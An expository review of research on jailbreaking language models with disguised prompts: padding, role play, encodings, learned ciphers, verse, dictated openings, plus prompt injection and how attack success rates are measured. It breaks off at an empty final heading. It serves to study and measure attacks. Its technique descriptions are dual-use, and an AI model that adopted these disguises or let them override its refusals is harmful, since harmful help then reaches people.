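# Jailbreaking with long, benign-looking prompts, and the role of instruction following

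## Jailbreaks, disguised prompts and the capabilities in question

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to give harmful help its developers trained it to refuse. The word comes from software security, where it means bypassing a manufacturer's restrictions on a device. Jailbreaks for chatbots spread through online forums soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and researchers have studied them systematically since 2023. Many disguise a harmful request as something else, such as a piece of fiction, a formatting job, or a question about a long document. Researchers disagree about whether models become easier or harder to fool in this way as their general abilities improve.

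### How a chat model learns to refuse

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers turn it into a chat model in stages. During pretraining, they adjust the model's parameters to better predict each next token in an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. The pretrained model can continue almost any kind of document, but when given a question, it may add more questions as readily as answer it. Developers then use instruction tuning to make the model tend to answer, training it further on requests paired with good answers and on people's preferences between rival answers.

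Safety training uses much the same methods, but with harmful requests for which the preferred response is a refusal. The same parameters therefore have to serve language modelling, instruction following and safety, and *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) traces many jailbreaks to conflicts among these aims. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), capability gains also come increasingly from techniques that developers apply after pretraining, the same phase in which a model learns to refuse.

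A model's refusal is a kind of text that training has made likely after certain prompts, rather than the output of a built-in rule that recognises forbidden requests and blocks them. Developers often add filters that inspect inputs and outputs, but these sit outside the model. Because chat models usually choose their tokens partly at random, a likely refusal can fail to appear. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, put 876 plainly worded harmful requests to four small models, twenty times each under varying conditions of randomness. Another model sorted the responses into refusals, partial answers and full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests drew more than one kind of response. Some of that variation is noise in the sorting, and larger models may well be more consistent. The differences between topics are more informative. Of the 112 requests concerning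 copyright, 89% fell below Larsen's threshold for a stable response, while none of the 15 concerning self-harm did. Larsen's explanation is that training gives clear guidance on self-harm but leaves the boundary around copyright vague, and one would expect such differences if refusal is a habit learned from examples.

### Forms of disguise

Wei and colleagues define a jailbreak attack as submitting a modified version P′ of a request P that the model would refuse, in the hope of getting an on-topic response to P. The modified prompt doesn't have to look harmless. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, used an automated search to find strings of tokens that made a model more likely to comply when added to a request, and these strings are mostly gibberish to a human reader. A disguised prompt is a narrower kind of jailbreak,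 in which a harmful request is worded, split up or surrounded by other text so that the whole looks like a harmless task.

The simplest disguise leaves the request intact and surrounds it with harmless material, such as a long document or a set of unrelated tasks. *When Refusals Fail* (2025), for instance, examines models that use software tools and pads their harmful assignments with irrelevant text. The prompt still contains, in plain words, everything the model would need to refuse, but those words are a small part of what the model reads.

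Other prompts present the request as an ordinary task, such as writing a scene, translating a passage or completing a structured form. In *Don't Listen To Me*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) collected 448 jailbreak prompts online and sorted them into five categories, including role play, structured responses and the simulation of an imaginary AI. They reserve the label "disguised intent" for prompts that pass a request off as research or a joke, but most of the other categories also give the model a task that looks harmless. In October 2026 the industry consortium MLCommons published results for eight open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The most effective attacks were role play and templates, followed by wrappers and schemas, which enclose the request in a structured format. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) infer that attacks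 that make a request seem legitimate succeed more often than attacks that only alter its spelling or encoding.

An attacker can also spread a harmful request over many innocent-looking pieces, so that it appears nowhere in the prompt. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, study prompts of this sort that end with a neutral question, so the model has to infer the aim from the pieces. As a control, they state the same request outright within harmless text of equal length. The comparison separates the difficulty of noticing a stated harmful aim from the difficulty of inferring an unstated one.

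Each of these disguises depends on something the model does well. A model that loses track of long documents will not find the buried request, one that cannot keep to a role or a format will do the recast task badly, and one that cannot piece together an aim scattered through the prompt will not act on it.

### The capabilities

Instruction following is the ability to do what a prompt asks, including its detailed constraints. The best-known test of it is IFEval, introduced by Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*. It uses instructions that a short program can check without judging the quality of the writing. The program might count the words, look for a required keyword, confirm that there are no commas, or check that the whole answer is valid JSON, a common data format. The test has 541 prompts, each containing at least one of 25 types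 of instruction. Strict scoring checks the response as written. Loose scoring also checks versions without markdown emphasis, without the first line or without the last, and passes the response if any version complies. This keeps a model from failing only because it opened with a pleasantry, but it occasionally passes a response that should fail, for example when removing a line brings an overlong answer under its limit.

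Scores can count individual instructions or only prompts in which the model met every instruction, which is a stricter measure. In late 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 met 84% of the instructions and satisfied 77% of the prompts in full, while Google's PaLM 2 S managed 56% and 43%. Those figures are now dated, and *MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026) lists several successors to IFEval, including FollowBench, IFBench and ComplexBench, with more varied constraints in more complex combinations. When building IFEval, Zhou and colleagues removed prompts whose instructions were incompatible, such as a demand for five paragraphs in fewer than twenty words. A high score therefore shows that a model follows compatible instructions. It doesn't show what the model does when an instruction conflicts with its safety training, which is the situation a jailbreak creates.

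The context window is the amount of text, measured in tokens, that a model can take in at once. In 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 had a window of 2,048 tokens, or a few pages. In February 2024, Google announced Gemini 1.5 Pro with a window of up to a million tokens, enough for several long novels, and other leading developers have since offered windows of that size. Experiments on refusal do not always use the full window. The longest prompts in Fu and colleagues' study are 64,000 tokens, about a sixteenth of a million-token window, and results at that length may not hold for longer prompts.

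In-context learning means picking up a task or pattern from examples in the prompt, without further training. A model that reads a few English sentences, each followed by its French translation, will translate the next sentence without being told to. Larger context windows leave room for more examples, and the mechanism is not limited to examples of harmless behaviour.

### Measuring an attack

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which an attack draws out a response judged harmful. For *n* requests, with *r*ᵢ the model's response to the attacked version of request *i*,

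$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(r_i),$$

where the judge *J*, a person or a model, returns 1 for a successful jailbreak and 0 otherwise. Judges make mistakes in both directions.

Most studies draw their requests from a few public collections. *AdvBench* (Zou and colleagues, 2023) contains 500 harmful strings, which an attack must get the model to reproduce exactly, and 500 harmful behaviours written as instructions, for which any reasonable attempt to comply counts as success. Jailbreak studies mostly use the behaviours, often only 50 or 100 of them. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) is broader, with 510 behaviours across seven areas of harm, including cybercrime, chemical or biological weapons, harassment and misinformation. Of these, 200 are plain requests much like AdvBench's, 100 ask for copyrighted text, 110 come with an image, and 100 come with a passage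 of context that the request refers to. HarmBench includes the contextual behaviours partly for realism, since a search engine can seldom answer a request about one specific document. Neither collection contains disguises, so each study adds its own attack.

A set of forbidden requests is a good test of jailbreaks only if the requests are actually harmful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a different set of 160 supposedly forbidden requests and found that it included a question about how to use dating apps successfully. They judged that only one of the ten requests in the political activities category clearly broke the relevant policy. Answering such requests raises the attack success rate (ASR), even though the model has done nothing wrong.

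Papers also differ in what they count as a successful jailbreak. Wei and colleagues counted any on-topic response, whatever its quality, while Fu and colleagues count only responses that their judge gives the top score on a five-point scale. Maple and colleagues score separately whether a response treats the harmful act as acceptable and whether it gives practical help with it, and the highest score on either is normally enough for a violation. They also tested the same requests without any attack. Across their eight models, the share of harmful responses was 11.1% without an attack and 18.7% with one, so the second figure alone would overstate the effect of the attacks.

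Then there is the number of tries. Suppose that a request has probability *p* of drawing a harmful response on any one attempt, and that attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in *N* attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) calculates that if an attack's chance of success on a single attempt, *p*, is 1%, the chance of at least one success in 90 attempts is about 60%, even though the attack is no better. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues ran a similar test on Llama 2 7B, an older open-weight model from Meta, using 50 undisguised AdvBench requests. With one attempt per request, none of their three judges counted any successes. With 100 responses per request, the judge that rated how specific and convincing each answer was counted at least one success for half of the requests. Published comparisons sometimes mix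 single-attempt rates with rates based on many attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues analyze one in which a new attack scored 89% and an established one 31% on the same model. The 89% was based on the most harmful-looking of 392 responses to each request, and the 31% on a single response.

The formula applies to one request at a time, and an average ASR doesn't show how the chance of success varies between requests. Two models can each have an ASR of 1% on a single attempt but differ greatly under repeated attempts. If every request has a 1% chance per attempt against the first model, ninety attempts raise its ASR to about 60%. If the second model always answers one request in a hundred and never answers the others, its ASR stays at 1% however many times an attacker tries. Converting a single-attempt rate into a best-of-*N* rate therefore requires knowing how the chances vary between requests.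 Both rates are useful, the single-attempt rate for describing someone who asks once and the best-of-*N* rate for describing a persistent attacker, who is usually the person a developer worries about.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is easily confused with jailbreaking because both can hide an instruction in harmless-looking text. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and wants something that the developers trained the model to withhold. In a prompt injection, a third party attacks the user by planting instructions in material that the model processes on the user's behalf, such as a web page or an email, and these instructions divert the model from its task. The requested action may be innocuous in itself, such as forwarding a message or recommending one product over another, so training the model to refuse harmful requests is little help. The model has to recognise that the instruction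 comes from someone with no authority to give it.

Maple and colleagues cite WASP, a test of prompt injection on models that browse the web. It measures separately whether the planted text diverted the model and whether the model then completed the attacker's task. A model can be diverted but lack the skill to complete the task, so a low completion rate does not show that it resisted the attack.

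Results on prompt injection are therefore only partly relevant to jailbreaks. If models that follow instructions better are also more likely to act on planted ones, that is some evidence that this skill makes them easier to misdirect. It does not show that the same tendency would overcome a trained refusal, because many injection experiments involve no refusal. Similarly, an update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recorded falling success rates for prompt injection as training methods improved, but disguised prompts could have become more or less effective over the same period.

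### The question and three answers

The abilities that make a model useful, above all following instructions and working with long texts, may also make disguised prompts more effective against it. One view is that they do, because a model that can carry out more elaborate tasks can also carry out more elaborately disguised ones. Another is that greater capability protects a model, because a model that understands a prompt better is more likely to recognize its purpose. A third is that safety training matters more than either ability, and that equally capable models can differ widely in what they refuse because their developers trained them differently.

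## The view that capability creates vulnerability

In spring 2023, Wei and colleagues ran 28 attacks against three chat models: OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. On every model, at least one attack worked for each of 32 harmful requests. They proposed two causes. Competing objectives arise when a prompt makes the model's training to refuse conflict with something else it has learned to do, such as following instructions. Mismatched generalization arises when the model understands a kind of input that its safety training never covered. They argued that larger models would still have both problems, and that mismatched generalization might get worse.

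### Competing objectives

An attacker can make a chat model's training objectives conflict by adding an innocent-looking instruction about the answer's form to a plainly harmful request. In one of Wei and colleagues' attacks, the instruction requires the reply to begin with words that rarely precede a refusal. The model has learned to obey harmless instructions, so it writes the opening, and its pretraining then makes it unlikely to refuse. Another attack sets style rules that exclude the usual wording of a refusal.

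Both attacks had similar controls. GPT-4 gave on-topic answers to 22% of the requests with the dictated opening and 6% with a neutral greeting instead. It answered 25% under the style rules and none when the rules were reversed. With 32 requests, these are differences of five and eight answers, so the exact figures mean little. The controls do suggest that the attacks worked because of what the instructions said, since extra text alone had little effect.

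Wei and colleagues trace the conflict to what training rewards, which a larger model does not change. Their example is InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model whose training method GPT-4 built on. Leaving out some detail, its last training stage adjusts the model $\pi$ to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi(z)\big].$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is a learned estimate of how much people would like answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The KL term measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of $\pi_0$, the model before this stage. The last term rewards the model for continuing to predict passages $z$ of ordinary pretraining text well. The developers choose the weights $\beta$ and $\gamma$. A refusal may raise $r$ but score worse on the other two terms, and adding parameters to the model doesn't remove either of those terms.

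The formula shows that scaling does not remove the trade-off, but it does not show that scaling makes it worse. A model that could reliably tell harmful requests from harmless ones could refuse only the harmful ones and give up little on the other terms. More capable models would presumably be better at telling them apart.

If objectives compete, models should sometimes help with requests that they have recognized as harmful, and later work has found this. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) examines reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. These models sometimes identified a risk in their reasoning and gave an unsafe answer anyway, often after a later step had overridden the earlier assessment. *HARC* (2026) finds that two small open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, have partly separate internal signals for recognizing harm and for refusing.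 It hypothesizes that some jailbreaks suppress the refusal signal whether or not the harm signal is present. Both results are consistent with competing objectives, but neither shows that instruction following is what overrides the refusal.

*Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026) addresses the conflict with pretraining more directly. It examines harmful texts that break off partway, where the model's tendency to continue text coherently works against refusing. Training a model to refuse abruptly in some of these cases made it more vulnerable in most of the categories not covered by the training. The training also helped more with complete prompts than with the unfinished ones it was meant for.

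### Mismatched generalization

Pretraining draws on far more varied text than safety training does, so a model may pick up abilities that the refusal examples don't cover. Wei and colleagues' clearest case is a standard encoding that computers use to send data as text. When harmful requests were written in this encoding, GPT-4 gave on-topic answers to 34% of them. GPT-3.5 Turbo did so for only 3%, and 91% of its responses were neither answers nor refusals, mostly because it couldn't understand the input. It also failed on a harmless question in the same encoding, so it was safe from this attack only because it lacked the ability the attack relied on.

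Other results from the same experiments suggest the opposite. A popular role-play prompt worked on 97% of the requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo but 75% with GPT-4. Wei and colleagues conclude that scale changes which attacks work and adds some new ones, which is a weaker claim than that larger models are easier to jailbreak overall. Their data could hardly have supported the stronger claim, because an attacker who tried every attack succeeded every time against all three models.

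They argue that each new ability, such as reading another language, decoding a text or interpreting a metaphor, will give a harmful request another form that the model can understand. These forms can be combined, so ten that work together in any combination give 1,023 variants, and twenty give over a million. Safety training can include examples of only some of them. If the model's refusals generalize from those examples less widely than its understanding does, each gain in capability increases the range of harmful requests that it understands but has not learned to refuse.

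Few people would dispute that new abilities add new forms a harmful request can take. Whether they make a model more vulnerable depends on how far refusal generalizes beyond the examples used in safety training. If the training teaches the model to recognize harm in any form it can read, covering a million combinations of forms takes no more examples than covering ten. If the model instead learns the surface features of the training prompts, developers will always be behind, because each new ability adds forms that the examples don't cover.

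Wei and colleagues also concluded that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. A filter can't detect harmful content in a text it is unable to decode.

### A disguise with adjustable difficulty

GPT-4 could read the encoded requests and GPT-3.5 Turbo could not, but this compares only two levels of capability. *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning* (Huang, Li and Tang, 2024) disguised requests in a code that models had to learn from examples in the prompt, and the code's difficulty could be adjusted in small steps. Models produced gibberish when the code was too hard, and they understood the request and refused when it was very easy. Attacks worked best at intermediate difficulty, where a model could still form an answer but often failed to refuse.

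The most effective difficulty tended to rise with the target's capability. Huang and colleagues go further and say that more capable models are hit harder. They base this on a series of tests with 35 requests and six attempts at each, in which the strongest model of a family had the highest peak. Google's Gemini models were an exception, with success rates that kept rising as the disguise became easier. Their larger test used 320 requests from HarmBench:

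| Target model | Attempts per request | ASR over all attempts | Average ASR on one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20 | 82.1% | 30.8% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 20 | 78.1% | 23.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 | 86.3% | 46.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 36 | 64.1% | 13.9% |
| GPT-4o | 40 | 59.1% | 9.7% |

The table lists each company's models from less to more capable, but the attack success rates don't consistently rise in that order. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most vulnerable of the five models, as the claim requires. However, Opus was less vulnerable than the smaller Haiku, and GPT-4o was less vulnerable than GPT-4o-mini. The unequal numbers of attempts don't explain this, because GPT-4o had a lower success rate than GPT-4o-mini despite facing more attempts. The models also rank the same in the single-attempt column, where the numbers are equal.

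Chance may explain some of the differences between models. With 320 requests, gaps of four or five points could easily be noise, though the eight points between Opus and Sonnet are harder to dismiss. The judging also affected the gaps, since Haiku and Opus were almost level, at 87.8% and 87.2%, before people removed false positives from a model's initial marking. Huang and colleagues also ran their full searches for the best difficulty only on the cheapest models, so GPT-4o may not have been tested at the difficulty that works best against it. The table is weak evidence against their claim and doesn't establish it.

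The claim that stronger models are "hit harder" holds up better if it refers to the quality of the harmful answers. Huang and colleagues gave the models a general knowledge test in the same disguise as the harmful requests. In their scaling comparison, the stronger model of a family kept more of its knowledge at the difficulty where attacks on it were most successful. A successful attack on a stronger model may therefore yield a more competent harmful answer, even if attacks on it succeed no more often.

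Their explanation also differs from mismatched generalization. They suspect that the model is overloaded, and is worse at judging whether the request is harmful because it has to handle the disguise and compose an answer at the same time. If so, a more capable model should refuse more often at any fixed difficulty, because it has more capacity to spare. It would be no safer only if the attacker responded by raising the difficulty.

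They also tested the idea that a filter should be as capable as the model it protects. They placed three models as filters around Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which answered 73.8% of the harmful requests without a filter. GPT-4o-mini lowered that rate by nine percentage points and wrongly blocked 12% of harmless requests. Claude 3 Haiku stopped nearly every attack but also blocked 96% of harmless requests. A second copy of Sonnet blocked no harmless requests but lowered the rate by only ten points. The weaker filters did badly, as Wei and colleagues would expect, but the equally capable one also failed to stop most attacks.

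### Later tests of the same idea

Comparisons between models mix differences in capability with differences in safety training. *Three Minds, One Legend* (Nguyen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) avoided much of this problem by testing one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning on and off. The tests used a disguise whose difficulty increased in six steps. Without reasoning, the attack success rate peaked at the second step. With reasoning, it peaked at the third step and was higher, at above 65%. At the easiest step, reasoning seemed to help the model resist. This is probably the cleanest support for the idea that the most effective level of difficulty rises with capability, although it covers only one model and one family of disguises.

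*When "Competency" in Reasoning Opens the Door to Vulnerability* (Handa, Zhang et al., 2024) states the view in its title, but its results are mixed. All four target models could read one of the disguises it tested. That disguise succeeded far more often with the smaller Llama 3.1 8B (88% of requests) than with Llama 3.1 70B (54%). It succeeded on 66% of requests with Gemini 1.5 Flash and 40% with GPT-4o.

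The baselines complicate that. The prompts also contained a sentence encouraging the model to comply, and with that sentence but no disguise, the two Llama models answered 66% and 48% of the requests, Gemini answered 8%, and GPT-4o answered none. The disguise therefore added 22 points for the small Llama, 6 for the large one, 58 for Gemini and 40 for GPT-4o. It added more for the two models that refused most without it, which is weak evidence for or against a link with capability. A harder version of the disguise, which only GPT-4o could read, raised that model's rate from 40% to 78%. Each test used 50 requests, so a single request changes a rate by two points.

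The most recent example is *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (Rivasseau, 2026). Three older or smaller models, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, complied but produced little more than gibberish, for an attack success rate of 0%. An attack of the same general type succeeded in every trial against Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, and in 80% of trials against Claude Sonnet 4.5, though that model's answers contained little detail. Rivasseau concludes that earlier models were not strong enough to be vulnerable.

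The view that capability creates vulnerability is too simple. Rivasseau took only five samples per model, with reasoning switched off, and adapted the difficulty to each target. The most capable model, GPT-5.5, mostly refused unless he added a second kind of attack. Huang and colleagues had already drawn harmful answers from older and weaker models in 2024 by making a similar disguise easier, so an attack that fails on a model at one difficulty may still work at another.

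### How far refusal spreads

Researchers still sort attacks by Wei and colleagues' two causes, as *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) does. The boundary between the causes is blurred, and *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (2026) suggests that in practice both probably operate at once. *SafeWork-R1* (2025) reports results for each cause separately. In multi-turn conversations, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave harmless replies to 97.4% of attacks based on competing objectives and 64.6% of those based on mismatched generalization, compared with 85.4% and 39.7% for GPT-4o. These figures come from only four attack methods, so they may reflect those methods as much as the causes. In single-turn attacks, the gap was small for GPT-4o, while Claude gave harmless replies more often to attacks based on mismatched generalization.

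Developers can clearly close individual gaps. The encoding that worked on 34% of requests to GPT-4 in 2023 worked on only 10% with GPT-4o when Handa and colleagues tested it. Nguyen, Zhao and colleagues found a rate of 0% for both OpenAI's o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The encoding still worked on 53% of requests to DeepSeek-R1, a capable Chinese model from early 2025. The tests used different requests and judges, so the comparison is rough, but capability alone seems unlikely to explain such a wide spread.

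The argument depends more on whether training generalizes to forms of attack it didn't include. An early result was discouraging. Claude v1.3 resisted every role-play attack that Wei and colleagues tried, and there is evidence that Anthropic had trained it to do so. But it also refused a harmless question in the same role-play wrapping and remained vulnerable to other attacks, so it seems to have learned to refuse the role-play format itself.

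Translation is a larger test, because it keeps a request's meaning but changes all of its wording. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) gave open models the HarmBench requests in 60 languages. Olmo 3.1 32B answered none of the original English requests but 13.7% of the translated ones. Qwen3.5 27B and GPT-OSS 20B answered under 1% in both cases, and Llama 3.3 70B answered a larger share in English than in translation. Refusal can evidently carry over to other languages, but it doesn't always.

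Neuwinger and colleagues then gave several smaller models extra safety training in 44 languages. The first round cut the average ASR of Olmo 3 7B from 21.5% to 4.3%, and languages left out of the training improved nearly as much as those included. The smaller study *ACTR* (2026) also found gains in four languages that its training had omitted. These results are the best evidence against the claim that the area left uncovered by safety training must keep growing. But the training also raised the share of harmless requests that Olmo refused because they resembled harmful ones from 2.7% to 28.4%, and further training lowered it only to 19.8%. Languages may also be an easy case, since models are trained on a great deal of translated text and can map one language onto another.

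*Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (Bisconti, Prandi et al., 2025) tested 25 models on 1,200 harmful requests, both in their original form and rewritten as verse by a model. Verse raised the average attack success rate (ASR) from 8% to 43%. The paper reports that smaller models refuse more consistently than larger ones from the same company, and suggests that the smaller ones may fail to understand the metaphors. OpenAI's GPT-5 family fits this pattern, with an ASR of 1.5% for the smallest model, 3.7% for the middle one and 6.1% for the largest. But the pattern reversed in several other families. The ASR was 23% for GPT-OSS 20B and 9% for the 120B version, and the larger Qwen and Llama models also had lower rates than the smaller ones. Rates varied far more between companies, from 5% for Anthropic's models to 72% for DeepSeek's.

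If the possible disguises multiply as the argument says, combinations of them should be even harder to cover with training examples. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (Shida, Imai and Kansa, 2026) reports that combining familiar techniques raised the ASR against GPT-OSS 20B from 14.3% to 71.4%, and presents this as support for mismatched generalization. The evidence is thin, because the two percentages correspond to success in one and five of seven categories of harm, on a single model. The paper's explanation, that the combination overwhelms the model's capacity for safety judgements, is also closer to the overload described by Huang and colleagues than to a gap in the training examples.

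### What the view predicts

Supporters can also cite inverse scaling in some prompt injection and distraction tests, and signs that larger models learn more readily from many harmful examples in a long prompt. But the view is worth testing only if it rules something out. The weakest form of the view is only that some attacks need abilities that weaker models lack. This is well supported, and it is compatible with capable models being safer overall.

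In its stronger form, the view is that among models with similar safety training, a more capable model is more vulnerable to the disguise that works best against it. If so, attacks on such models should succeed more often as instruction following or long-context ability improves, provided that the attacker can adapt the disguise to each model. A fixed disguise should instead fail on models too weak to understand it, succeed on models that can just understand it, and may fail again on models that understand it easily and refuse. A low success rate against a weak model supports the view only if the model misunderstood the request.

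It would count against this view if, among similarly trained models that can all read a disguise, the more capable ones refused more often even after the attacker had adapted to them. It would also count against the view if safety training on a few disguises carried over to unfamiliar ones, including those that depend on abilities the model gained later, without making the model refuse many more harmless requests. If vulnerability varied more among models with similar abilities than between stronger and weaker models, capability might still matter, but it would be a poor guide to which models are easy to jailbreak.

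## The view that capability protects

A disguise works by hiding a harmful aim or drawing attention away from it, so a model that reads more carefully should be harder to fool. A capable model can work out what an answer would be used for, even if the prompt presents the task as fiction or formatting. It should also apply its safety training more consistently, because it can learn a general idea of harm and apply it to requests unlike any in its training, whereas a weak model may only have learned to refuse prompts that contain certain words. A stronger model should also be harder to overload with a complicated disguise, and time to reason before answering may also help.

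Supporters of this view can grant that some attacks work only on capable models. They need only claim that as models improve, there are fewer disguised requests that a model can follow but can't recognize as harmful.

### Early comparisons

Some evidence for the view predates ChatGPT. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, asked 324 crowdworkers to get Anthropic's chat models to say harmful things, and collected almost 39,000 attempts. The models had 2.7, 13 or 52 billion parameters, and each size came in four versions. Larger models were harder to attack only in the version trained on human feedback to be helpful and harmless. Size made no clear difference for the plain language model, the one prompted to be harmless, or the one that drafted sixteen answers and kept the least harmful.

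Size alone gave no protection, but it seemed to make safety training more effective. That is uncertain, because larger chat models also had larger models grading their answers during training. The largest chat model had the largest grader, so it may have had better safety training.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, compared many more models and found a slight tendency in the opposite direction, with more capable models being easier to jailbreak. They scored the general capability of 26 chat models using twelve standard tests, then checked how closely the models' capability ranking matched their ranking on various safety tests. For jailbreaks, the safety score was the share of attacks that failed. Its correlation with capability was −0.31 for jailbreak prompts written by people and −0.43 for those written by another model. These correlations are fairly weak, and the attacks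 were ready-made prompts that did not adapt to each target.

The same study also found that more capable models were much better at recognizing what is wrong but hardly any better at keeping to a rule under pressure, which suggests why greater understanding might not be enough. Scores on ETHICS, a test of recognizing everyday moral norms, correlated strongly with capability (0.82). The correlation was 0.58 for IFEval, the test of instruction following, and only 0.16 for a test in which users try to talk or trick a model into breaking a rule it has been given.

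### Six hundred pairs of attacker and target

The largest study behind the protective view is *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025). It covers more than 600 pairings in which one model red-teamed another, meaning it attacked the other to find its weaknesses. The researchers used 22 open-weight models as attackers and removed their safety training so that they would not refuse to take part. The 29 targets included unmodified open models and closed commercial ones such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

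The study used four published attack methods, in which the attacking model writes prompts like those a person might write, using role play or emotional appeals, for example. Three of the methods send single prompts, and the fourth builds up its attack over a conversation. Attackers had up to 25 attempts at each of the first 50 behaviours in HarmBench, and a behaviour counted as a success if any attempt worked. For each pair of attacker and target models, the study kept the result of the most successful method. It measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning in 14 subject areas.

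More capable models were better attackers. Their average success rate rose almost linearly with their MMLU-Pro score, with a rank correlation above 0.84. Success correlated most strongly with scores in subjects such as psychology, and less strongly with scores in the natural sciences. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that attacking draws on skill at persuasion, though they note that a multiple-choice test doesn't measure that skill directly.

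The comparison between targets used the highest attack success rate (ASR) that any attacker achieved against each one. This rate declined gradually as the target's score approached that of the strongest attacker, about 0.62, and fell steeply beyond it. A fitted curve explained 83% of the variation (*R*² = 0.83). The fit excluded four early Llama models that were far harder to jailbreak than their scores would suggest, probably because of their safety training.

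Panfilov and colleagues cite Ren and colleagues as finding the same relationship between capability and jailbreaks. This appears to be a misreading, because the negative correlations in Ren and colleagues' study are with the share of attacks that failed. The two studies found opposite relationships, and Ganguli and colleagues' result is the better precedent.

The steep part of the curve also depends on an uneven comparison. The targets well above 0.62 were all closed models. Because of cost, two of the four attack methods were never used against them, and a third was used only with the strongest attackers. The two omitted methods were weaker overall but tended to do better against the more robust open models. Since a target's vulnerability is the best result over all the methods used on it, the missing attacks could make the closed models look safer than they are. Their developers may also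 have trained them more thoroughly to refuse.

### The capability gap curve

Panfilov and colleagues then fitted a separate curve for each target, which predicts ASR from how far the attacker's ability exceeds or falls short of the target's. They express both quantities in log-odds. If something happens with probability $p$, its odds are $p/(1-p)$, and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of that. With $a$ for the attacker's MMLU-Pro score and $t$ for the target's, both as fractions, the capability gap is

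$$\delta=\ln\frac{a}{1-a}-\ln\frac{t}{1-t}.$$

The gap is zero when the two models score equally and negative when the target scores higher. Log-odds give extra weight to differences near the top of the scale. A rise from 0.20 to 0.30 and one from 0.89 to 0.99 are both ten points, but the second removes about nine-tenths of the remaining errors. The predicted ASR then follows from a straight line in log-odds:

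$$\ln\frac{\mathrm{ASR}}{1-\mathrm{ASR}}=k\delta+b.$$

Here $k$ sets how sharply success depends on the gap, and $b$ sets the success rate of an evenly matched attacker. Converted back into percentages, the line becomes a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is steep in the middle and flattens near 0% and 100%. A small change in the gap therefore affects the success rate most when an attack works about half the time.

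Take Qwen 2.5 72B as the target. Its score is 0.63, or 0.53 in log-odds, and its fitted values are $k=2.05$ and $b=2.83$. Vicuna 7B, a weak attacker, scores 0.21, or −1.32 in log-odds. The gap is about −1.86, and $2.05\times(-1.86)+2.83$ is about −0.98, which corresponds to an ASR of 27%. The same calculation for two stronger attackers gives much higher rates:

| Attacker | MMLU-Pro score | Gap to Qwen 2.5 72B | Predicted ASR |
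|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 0.21 | −1.86 | 27% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.46 | −0.69 | 80% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.62 | −0.04 | 94% |

The last attacker is a version of the target without safety training, and it scores slightly lower than the target. These figures are predictions from a fitted line, and the actual results vary around it. Across all targets, the lines explain an average of 64% of the variation in log-odds, and using the plain difference in scores lowers that only to 61%. The general pattern also held for a second set of requests, about catastrophic harms, although success rates were higher.

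A curve of this kind compares many attackers against one target of fixed capability, so it shows that stronger attackers succeed more often. Testing whether capability protects the target requires holding the attacker fixed and comparing targets, ideally models from the same family that had similar safety training.

In the published fits, the relation between model size and vulnerability differs between families. With Vicuna 7B as the attacker, the predicted ASR falls from 84% for Qwen 2.5 0.5B to 27% for the 72B version, consistent with the protective view. But for Llama 3.1 it rises from 14% for the 8B model to 22% for the 70B model. With the strongest attacker, the two Qwen models are almost equally vulnerable (97% and 94%), while the larger Llama is again more vulnerable than the smaller one (85% and 69%). The fits also predict that the largest model is more vulnerable than the smallest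 in the Llama 2, 3 and 3.2 series.

The Llama results are closer to the opposing view, that greater capability makes a model more vulnerable. They could also mean that Meta's safety training was more effective on its small models. Either way, the overall decline across 29 targets doesn't show that making a given model more capable would make it safer.

Panfilov and colleagues applied the Qwen 2.5 curve to closed reasoning models from Google and OpenAI that they had not used to fit it, and it closely matched the results. Those models were all more capable than every attacker, and most attacks on them failed. The gap is evidently a useful guide to how recent models will fare against weaker attackers, even if it partly reflects the better safety training that more capable models have had.

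### The same requests, plain and disguised

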